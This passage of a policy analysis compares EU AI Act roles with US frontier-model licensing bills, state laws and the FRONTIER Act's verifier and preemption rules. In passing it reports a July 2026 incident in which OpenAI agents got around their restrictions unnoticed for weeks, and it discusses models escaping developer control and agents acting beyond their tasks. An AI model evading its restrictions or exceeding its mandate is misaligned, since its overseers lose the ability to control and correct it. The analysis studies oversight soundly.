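When the supermarket chain's manager uploads 200 CVs to an office assistant and asks for the best ten, the chain does not become the provider of a model, because the manager has not trained one. It may still become the provider of a high-risk system, depending largely on what the assistant's provider has said about using it for hiring.

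If the provider markets the assistant for any task without properly excluding hiring, the European Commission's draft guidelines count hiring as an intended purpose. Using the assistant to rank applicants then doesn't change its purpose, so the chain remains a deployer and the provider owes the duties. If the provider has properly excluded hiring, the chain may have given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose, in which case Article 25(1) would make the chain the provider.

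It is uncertain how much use makes someone a provider. Schnurr concludes that a company clearly becomes one if it builds a recruiting tool on a general assistant, with a prompt template that turns a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist. He is less sure about HR staff who rank candidates themselves but ask an assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. The draft guidelines, as Mayer Brown summarises them, draw a useful line between directing a person to relevant data, which can be preparatory, and giving a specific recommendation or evaluation, which plays a decisive role.

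On that basis, a chain whose managers regularly ask the assistant for the best ten would have a weak argument that it has not become the provider. Its argument would be stronger if one manager did this once against company policy, because the chain could say that it never gave the assistant a new purpose.

A chain that does become the provider would, from December 2027, owe all of a provider's duties for a product it did not build and cannot inspect. Article 25(2) would not require the assistant's provider to help, because a provider that excludes high-risk uses clearly enough is also released from the duty to cooperate. The chain would therefore have little claim to the documentation it needs. In practice, it would have to stop using the assistant to rank applicants or buy a tool made for the purpose.

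Assistants that act on their own make responsibility harder to assign. If a manager asks one to fill a vacancy, it might rank the applicants along the way, though nobody asked it to. Schnurr thinks Article 25(1) is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. The Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published its draft on classification in May 2026.

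## US proposals to license frontier models

In the EU, a company can release even the most capable general-purpose model on the day it files its safety report. Since 2023, American senators and campaign groups have proposed several ways to make developers of frontier models wait. US bills usually identify these models by the compute used to train them. Some proposals would require a licence or a government test, and another would halt advanced development until a regulator exists. Congress has enacted none of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, finds a similar pattern in the states, where the strictest approaches failed and more moderate ones became law.

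### A licence for the developer

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology. They released a short outline for an AI law on 7 September 2023, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). In the version from Senator Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Companies would have to register information about their models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

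Some developers would need a licence because of what their model can do, and others because of how people use it. This resembles the EU's model tier and system tier, except that the developer holds the licence in both cases. If a police force bought a facial recognition product, the model's developer would need a licence, but the police would not.

The conditions mostly concern how the company works. The outline does not require the oversight body to find any particular model safe, so a licensed company could apparently keep releasing models as long as its procedures were good. This would be like the FAA certifying an aircraft manufacturer as competent without examining its designs. The outline also has no compute threshold and does not define "sophisticated", so it is hard to tell how many companies would need a licence.

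In one respect, it would help the software firm with the recruitment tool more than the EU Act does. Developers would have to tell the companies that deploy their systems about a model's limitations, accuracy and safety, whereas Annex XII of the Act does not mention accuracy.

### Clearance for each release

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed to license the release of individual models. Romney called the plan "a starting point for discussion" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Reed's office. The plan's text, listed in AGORA as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. To be covered, a model must also be broadly capable, or intended for bioengineering,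 chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report large customers and verify their identities. The developer would notify the overseer before training, build in safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and protect the model from theft. It would not need permission to train the model, but before release the model would have to pass an evaluation and the developer would have to obtain a licence. The evaluation would cover only whether the safeguards against those four threats were sufficient, so a model that underrated parents returning from leave could still pass.

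The licence would also determine how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, and a riskier one might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. The senators left open who should decide, but suggested the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or an interagency body modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment.

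MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the framework but objected that it dealt only with misuse. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, wanted it to also cover systems that escape their developers' control, since these could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them mean well.

When the senators turned the framework into a bill in December 2024, they dropped the licence. Under AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a new office in the Department of Commerce would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it and send in the results. The office would compare the model with a baseline of what a person could do without it. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen, the evaluation should measure how much more the explanation helps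 someone than a library would.

The office could then review the model within 90 days and prohibit its release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough. The developer could ask for a second review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could face up to ten years in prison.

However, the office would not have to review every model. The December bill bans the release of a model that the office has prohibited, but it does not itself make the developer wait out the 90 days, and it leaves timelines to later regulations. Unless those regulations provided otherwise, a developer that heard nothing could release its model, which the April framework did not allow.

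The bill would also have required the owners of very large data centres to report them. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At that rate, a data centre would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. The bill lapsed without becoming law.

### A permit for each stage

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted the government to step in much earlier. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a complete draft bill that would create a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The newsletter writer Zvi went through the draft section by section in *RTFB*.

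By his account, a system trained with at least 10^24 FLOP would initially be of medium concern. Its developer would register a training plan, test the system every month, and stop training and report if it scored 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks. A system would be of high concern if it had a capability that could pose major security risks, or if it was at or very near the frontier. Such a system would need four separate permits:

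- a hardware permit, for a specific collection of computing hardware;
- a training permit, for a specific system and its declared features;
- a permit to possess the model's weights (its trained parameters);
- a deployment permit, for the final version and a specific set of users.

A developer that substantially changed the model or who could use it would have to apply again. Makers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form shorter than two pages.

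Three randomly chosen officials, with help from private technical evaluators, would decide each application within 60 days. They would score the application on factors such as evidence that the system is aligned (reliably does what its developers intend), plans for monitoring the system and shutting it down, and the danger that it could spread by itself. They would also score the applicant's resources and reputation. An unsuccessful applicant could appeal to a board and then to the courts.

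A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) narrowed its plan, exempting developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. Independent auditors would have to certify other developers' safeguards, and a federal office would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit.

### Testing first, and perhaps licensing later

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request, but it would not require a licence. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million per day.

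The department would run classified tests, including attempts by expert attackers to get around the safeguards, and give the developer a formal report. The bill bars developers from deploying a model without taking part, but it sets no pass mark and does not give the department power to refuse deployment. A developer that took part could therefore release a model even if the tests showed that it could help build a biological weapon.

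The duty to participate can start before training begins, because the bill counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to start a training run. The bill would probably also cover a model that is still being tested, while lawyers doubt that the EU Act does.

Licensing is only a possible next step. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would recommend that Congress create a permanent oversight system, including certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

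The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no later action as of June 2026. A much longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a section with the same two headings, one on the obligation to participate and the other on the evaluation programme.

### A pause, and a voluntary review

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go further than licensing. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. A cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the ban could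 face up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban.

The sponsors have not specified a threshold for the pause, or whether each model would need approval once the pause ended. For the ban, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Hawley and Blumenthal's narrower 2025 definition requires a system to perform at that level across most domains, operate autonomously for long periods, and have the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. A broad range can be much less than most, so the Sanders-Casar ban might permanently prohibit some of the systems that the pause is only meant to delay.

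Under a Trump administration executive order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government access to certain advanced models before release, for a review of up to 30 days that focuses on cyber capabilities and other national-security concerns. The review is officially optional, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, nonetheless calls the arrangement a licensing system. It argues that the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic is an implicit threat to every other developer.

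If that is right, developers bear the burden of a licence without its protections. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check what standard a model has to meet. The December 2024 bill would have entitled a developer to reasons for a decision and a right to appeal it.

### Two meanings of "deployment"

Under the EU Act, a supermarket chain that uses a recruitment tool is the deployer, but in most of the American proposals the developer deploys the model. The December 2024 bill and the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill define "deploy" almost identically, as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by publishing it as open source. California's statute on frontier models, which CounselStack reproduces, similarly defines it as making a model available to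 a third party.

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant that drafts discharge letters and runs on a frontier model. Under both federal bills, the AI company deployed the model when it opened its API to customers, and the hospital does not count as deploying anything. The hospital could connect the assistant to its patient records and let it suggest drug doses, and neither bill would require anyone to check whether the hospital's doctors could catch a wrong dose.

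The 2023 outline uses "deployment" in two senses. Developers would have to test their models before "deployment", meaning release, but the outline also sets duties for companies "deploying" AI in high-risk or consequential situations. These companies would not need a licence, but they would have to tell people when AI helps make decisions about them and allow a human review.

| Proposal | What the developer needs | What a hospital using the model needs |
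|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley outline, 2023 | A licence for the company | Notice to patients and human review |
| Romney framework, April 2024 | A licence for each release | No licence, but possibly vetting as a customer |
| Romney bill, December 2024 | An evaluation and notice, subject to a veto | Nothing, unless it fine-tunes the model |
| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 | Permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Possibly a permit, if it runs the model itself |
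| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Participation in government tests | Nothing, unless it substantially modifies the model |
| Sanders-Casar bill, 2026 | Review under rules not yet written | Not specified |

The December 2024 bill is stricter on fine-tuning than the EU's rules. It counts anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer, whereas the European Commission looks for fine-tuning that uses a third of the original training compute. Under the bill, a hospital that fine-tuned a covered model on its own letters could therefore have duties on cybersecurity and adversarial testing, but it would not be deploying the model unless it gave outsiders access.

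When a proposal has separate permits for training and deployment, the same company usually needs both. The equivalent in aviation would be requiring the manufacturer to have one permit to build a prototype and another to sell the aircraft, while the airline would need none.

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft comes closest to an operating licence. Its deployment permit is for a specific set of users, and Zvi lists using a frontier model without a permit among its minor offences. A cloud company that ran somebody else's model might well need its own permit. The hospital would more likely come under the AI company's permit as a user, and the scoring criteria Zvi lists do not include the competence of users' staff. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes licences for "AI developers and operators", but these too are for frontier models above set compute thresholds, so by "operators" it probably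 means the companies running the models.

The gap makes sense given the senators' concerns, because a hospital's competent use of a model would not stop someone else from using it to make a nerve agent. A release licence is much less useful against harms that come from how an organisation uses a model.

### The case for prior licensing

The argument for making developers get permission first depends on five premises:

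1. The most capable models could help people cause harm on an enormous scale, or could cause it themselves.
2. Developers will not do enough to prevent this on their own.
3. After a release, it may be too late to act.
4. A regulator can find out beforehand which models are safe enough.
5. The harm prevented is worth the delays, the mistakes and any loss of competition.

Someone who rejects the first premise has no reason to consider the rest of the argument. Zvi supports the core of the Center for AI Policy's draft but agrees that people who see little risk of catastrophe should oppose any version of it.

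On the second point, the group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, argues that private companies lack the right incentives, which seems correct. A company that holds back a model loses customers to its rivals, while most of the harm from an engineered pandemic would fall on other people. Making companies liable for damage, as the group's draft also does, would help, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Sanders's office also cites an incident in July 2026, when more than a thousand AI agents at OpenAI got around their restrictions and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is good evidence that a developer can lose control of its own models, but it doesn't support a release licence in particular, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. Only rules on development, such as a training permit or the Sanders-Casar pause, would have applied in time.

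The third premise is much stronger for open-source models, which nobody can recall once they are released, than for models behind an API. Romney and his colleagues allowed for this by reserving open-source release for low-risk models. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, officials would weigh the benefits of openness and could not refuse such models automatically. But Zvi calculates that an open model would fail five of the eight considerations for deployment because, for instance, its developer could not trace users or shut the model down. He concludes that the draft would in effect ban open models of high concern, and he supports such a ban.

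#### Who could afford a licence

The most common objection to the fifth premise is that licensing protects the companies that are already ahead. Lawfare warns that excessively complex rules could lock in the dominance of a few powerful companies. The usual reply is that a high threshold, such as 10^26 operations or $1 billion of training costs, exempts small firms. In *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a Hyperdimensional essay on an earlier state bill, Dean Ball answers that large companies are also best able to capture their regulator. And if lawmakers extend the rules to cheaper models that perform as well, as the California bill did, the rules cover startups too. Lawmakers have a reason to extend them, because a compute threshold misses a dangerous model trained efficiently. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, therefore wants several thresholds, with the rules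 applying to a model that meets any one of them.

A high threshold protects small firms that build on other companies' models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), supporters of regulating models count this as an advantage because the burden falls on developers rather than users. But it does not protect a new company large enough to challenge the leaders, the kind of company that should matter most in competition policy. The December 2024 bill merely expresses the view that new requirements should not bar new entrants.

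The Center for AI Policy's draft would have officials score an applicant's reputation. Zvi worries that a government could use this discretion to lock out newcomers or refuse a permit to Elon Musk. He also recognizes that a determined company can satisfy fixed rules on paper while ignoring their purpose. It would be better to judge the model and the safeguards without scoring the applicant's reputation.

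Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects on constitutional grounds. He calls the draft a system of prior restraint, the legal term for a government ban on speech before publication. Zvi dismisses this as crying wolf without addressing the argument. The objection would be most serious for open-source releases, because there the developer is publishing a file.

#### Who would do the judging

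A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, and most such people work for the companies it would regulate. The December 2024 bill would have let its office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules, borrow staff from other agencies and spend $50 million. The Center for AI Policy's draft allows higher pay for many posts. It also bars people from senior positions if they have worked at a frontier company in the previous three years, which reduces the risk of regulatory capture but excludes many of the best candidates.

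Using an existing department could be quicker, since the Department of Energy already has national laboratories, supercomputers and experience with classified work. Using independent auditors, as in the 2025 version of the group's plan, would reduce the number of experts the government has to employ, though it would still need enough to recognise a bad audit. Staffing therefore seems to limit licensing to very few models, but not to rule it out.

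#### Whether the tests are good enough

The fourth premise is the weakest. Zvi complains that the Center for AI Policy's draft leaves the approval criteria almost entirely to the new agency, so a company could spend a fortune training a model without knowing what would get it approved, and the agency might not know either. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether AI could be approved the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, with the company required to run experiments and the government deciding on the basis of the results. They find that this approach fits AI badly in several ways, because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are too uncertain to estimate reliable odds, and several organisations share the work of building and running a system. They think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could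 overcome some of these problems.

The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill is a reasonable response, because it would collect test results before Congress decided what a licence should require. Its weakness is that, until Congress decided, the department could find that a model was extremely dangerous and have no power under the bill to stop its release. The December 2024 bill would have granted that power. If testing were compulsory and officials could veto releases that posed clear and severe dangers, they would need far less certainty than if they had to license every release. They would only have to show that a particular model was too dangerous, and would not have to certify all the others as safe.

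## Development rules and use rules in US state law and federal bills

Congress has passed none of the licensing proposals, but the states have passed two other kinds of law. Some require companies that train frontier models to publish and report certain information. Others set duties for employers, lenders and landlords that use software to help make decisions about people. The two kinds are mostly in separate statutes, with few links between them. Federal bills from 2026 would use the same division to determine which rules Congress takes over and which it leaves to the states.

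### What states ask of frontier developers

California's SB 53 was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

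Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to others, send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. They generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

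California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by SB 53, requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to comply with its own framework. The state can therefore penalise a developer for breaking its commitments, but the developer largely chooses them. The EU's code of practice gives companies similar freedom over risk tiers. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or permission to release a model.

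New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. WXXI News and Mondaq reported in 2026 that developers must register from November 2026 and that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first big federal draft appeared in June 2026.

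### What states and cities ask of users

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) contrasts SB 53 with consumer AI laws in states such as Colorado, Texas and Utah. Colorado's law is the closest of these to the EU's rules on high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. The supermarket chain would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the recruitment tool's impact, tell applicants about the tool, and let rejected applicants appeal, with human review where feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and changed it again in 2026, so the 2024 version is useful here mainly for its structure.

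New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it shortlists 20 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result can publish it and keep using the tool, unless discrimination law forbids this.

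### What a builder can demand from the model's maker

The EU Act requires the AI company to give the software firm information about its model, but SB 53 does not. The firm can read the AI company's public report, but the risk assessments in it concern catastrophes and will not help the firm find out how well the model reads Polish CVs.

Colorado's 2024 text came closer, because it required the developer of a high-risk system to give deployers the documentation they needed for their impact assessments, including known limitations. But the developer was whoever made the system, so the software firm would have owed documents to the supermarket chain, while the AI company, whose model isn't specific to hiring, would probably have owed the firm nothing.

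California's AB 2013 also helps the firm a little, since it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, much as the EU Act does. For anything else, such as error rates or warnings about a new version, the firm has to rely on its contract.

### From a long draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered frontier models, workforce training, cybersecurity and research. Its frontier provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

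*The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have required large developers to have an audit by a licensed outside body every six months. Its transparency duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split up the package and put the frontier safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July.

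The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The bill does not cover a recruitment tool that ranks thousands of parents too low.

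The bill's duties increase with the size of the company:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount, if it has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also a public framework, a yearly audit, registration, and reports on risks from internal use |
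| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

Companies have to meet both financial conditions to move up a tier. A company that had spent $5 billion on AI but had not yet sold anything would not count as large, however dangerous its models were. The government could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend coverage to a dangerous model that someone had trained cheaply. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its compute threshold.

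#### Reports, but no waiting period

A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework, as in California. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents, and an outside auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed it.

A developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it releases the model. As in the EU, it can do both on the same day. The report covers the model's intended use, supported languages, restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments.

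The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. It explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally, so it avoids much of the European argument over whether the law applies to unreleased models. The 72 hours start only when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the deadline would not have helped until the company noticed what its agents were doing.

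Large developers would also have to register. The bill forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The company files the statement, which contains only its names, addresses, owners and contacts, and pays a fee. This differs from a licence because the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a complete statement on the ground that the company or its model seems unsafe.

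### A licence for the verifier

The FRONTIER Act would require a licence for the organisations that check developers, rather than for the developers themselves. To get one, an independent verification organisation would have to convince the Under Secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verifier.

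The yearly auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass the audit by following a weak one. The verifier also judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The bill requires this review only of the largest companies, whereas the June draft would have required it of all large developers.

The verifier must report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill itself does not require the developer to make the changes, or to hold back a model while the verifier is dissatisfied.

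The verifier's standard is also unusual. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits could pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is $10 billion. The standard therefore allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. Competent verifiers could also easily disagree about both the expected benefits and the expected damage.

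Developers choose their own licensed verifier, so they have a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill counters this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a good incentive to report problems in writing.

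The threat of a lawsuit would add much less, because the bill gives licensed verifiers immunity from almost all claims over catastrophes. The exception is claims for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

### Who can stop a model

A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. This is the only power in the bill to stop a model because it is too dangerous, and it applies to frontier developers of any size.

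The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to solve the problem. If there is no time for that, the Secretary can issue the order first. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has another 30 to hold it and decide. The Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

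The order can be limited to certain uses. For example, the Secretary could bar a model from cybersecurity work but let a hospital keep using it to draft discharge letters. An order covers altered versions of the model and, generally, later models trained largely on its outputs. But it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not stop someone acting independently who had already downloaded an open-source model.

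Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make stopping a model harder. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could act only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Outside evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours.

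The main difference is when a judge becomes involved. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company generally cannot challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, unless it argues that the law is unconstitutional. A Secretary with a weak case could therefore keep a product off the market for up to six weeks. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could keep selling the model until a judge ruled against it.

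Anthropic would be subject to this law, so it has an obvious interest in making models hard to stop. Its concern about political misuse is still reasonable, since critics already accuse the administration of using export controls to pressure AI companies. A federal judge can also issue a temporary order very quickly when the evidence is ready.

But officials may have to act on a single verifier's warning before the evidence is complete, and the FRONTIER Act is better for that case. Its weakness would be easier to correct than the one in Anthropic's draft, because Congress could keep the provisional order and let a judge review it within a few days.

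Both proposals would prevent other federal agencies from halting models in their own way. The FRONTIER Act's version would bind even the President, but only when the stated reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration could still restrict a model for another reason.

### Which state laws Congress would override

The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. As eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains, it would not have affected rules on deployment, distribution, offering or use, or laws that apply to everyone. California could not have enforced SB 53 during that period, but New York City could still have required bias audits from employers.

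The case for this division is that an AI company trains one model for the whole country and can't easily train fifty versions, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone. By contrast, an employer in New York City can follow the city's hiring rules without affecting employers in Texas. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would put America behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

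Opponents of the draft's preemption argue that states act when Congress does not. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" and said that restricting them would be a generational mistake. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also opposed the preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that critics consider development the stage that matters most for safety.

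The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, overrides state laws that impose new duties on AI developers for disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws survive.

This preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's, but it has no expiry date. It also protects developers that have no duties under the bill. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the federal threshold, would not have to publish anything about catastrophic risk under the bill, and no state could require it to. The case for a single national rule is much weaker when that rule imposes no duties. The bill also prevents states from requiring official approval before a company releases a model, where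 the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk, so states could not create the sort of frontier licence that Congress has declined to create.

#### A chatbot that must refuse

Suppose a state requires chatbots to refuse requests for instructions on making a nerve agent. An AI company could comply by training its model to refuse or by adding a filter to the chatbot without changing the model. It is therefore unclear whether the state is regulating how companies build models or how they offer them.

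Under the June draft, the answer would probably depend on how the state wrote its law. A law ordering companies to train their models to refuse would specifically regulate development, so the draft would override it. A law requiring only that the chatbot refuse would look like a rule on offering a product, because a company could comply with a filter. The company might reply that filters are easy to get around, so only retraining would really work. That is a fair technical point, but the draft's wording favours the state. A law about a chatbot's answers does not specifically regulate development merely because retraining is the best way to comply.

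Under the FRONTIER Act, the state has a stronger case. A duty to refuse falls outside the three preempted areas of disclosure, audits and incident reporting, even if the state orders the developer to retrain the model. A developer could point to another clause, which preserves state rules on deployers and users only if those rules impose no duties on developers about training or release. But that clause is an exception to the preemption, so it is irrelevant to a law that the preemption doesn't cover.

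A state could order a company to make its chatbot safer, but it would have more trouble checking that the company had complied. If the state required outside experts to test the chatbot's refusals and the company to publish the results, the bill would override both requirements, because help with a nerve agent is a catastrophic risk.

If the state instead requires the chatbot to refuse to encourage self-harm in children, it could also require testing, because the bill expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harmful AI, including content that promotes self-harm.

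The same line matters for any state that wants to copy the EU's duty to inform builders. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries. The draft would probably also have preempted a state law requiring the AI company to describe its training data to the software firm. Such a law would be more likely to survive under the FRONTIER Act, as long as the information concerned matters such as accuracy or bias and not catastrophic risk.

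### The bill after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the FRONTIER Act may change as a result. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

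The change to preemption would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would replace California's 15-day deadline, but a state could add stricter audits. Courts would still have to decide how to treat a state law that was stricter in some respects and looser in others. Developers would lose the single national standard that made the original bill attractive to them, which may explain why Obernolte has not signed on.

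The current bill expires with the old Congress in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several competing proposals, including Representative Ted Lieu's bill to require a means of shutting AI systems down. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, has won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification.

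Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need there. They would also need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that even in June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on AI companies. A version that lets states go further would probably win fewer Republican votes than the one Obernolte helped to write.

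## Whether a model can be judged safe apart from its use

Article 55 of the EU Act, California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to consider a model's dangers before anyone knows everything that other companies will build on it. The premise is that some dangers already exist when training ends. A model that can write code to break into a web browser can do so before a software firm puts it in a recruitment tool, and the developer is better placed than the firm to discover and restrict this ability.

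A regulator that approved models would need a stronger version of this premise. One approval could cover every company that builds on a model only if the regulator's finding held in all their products.

### The phishing email

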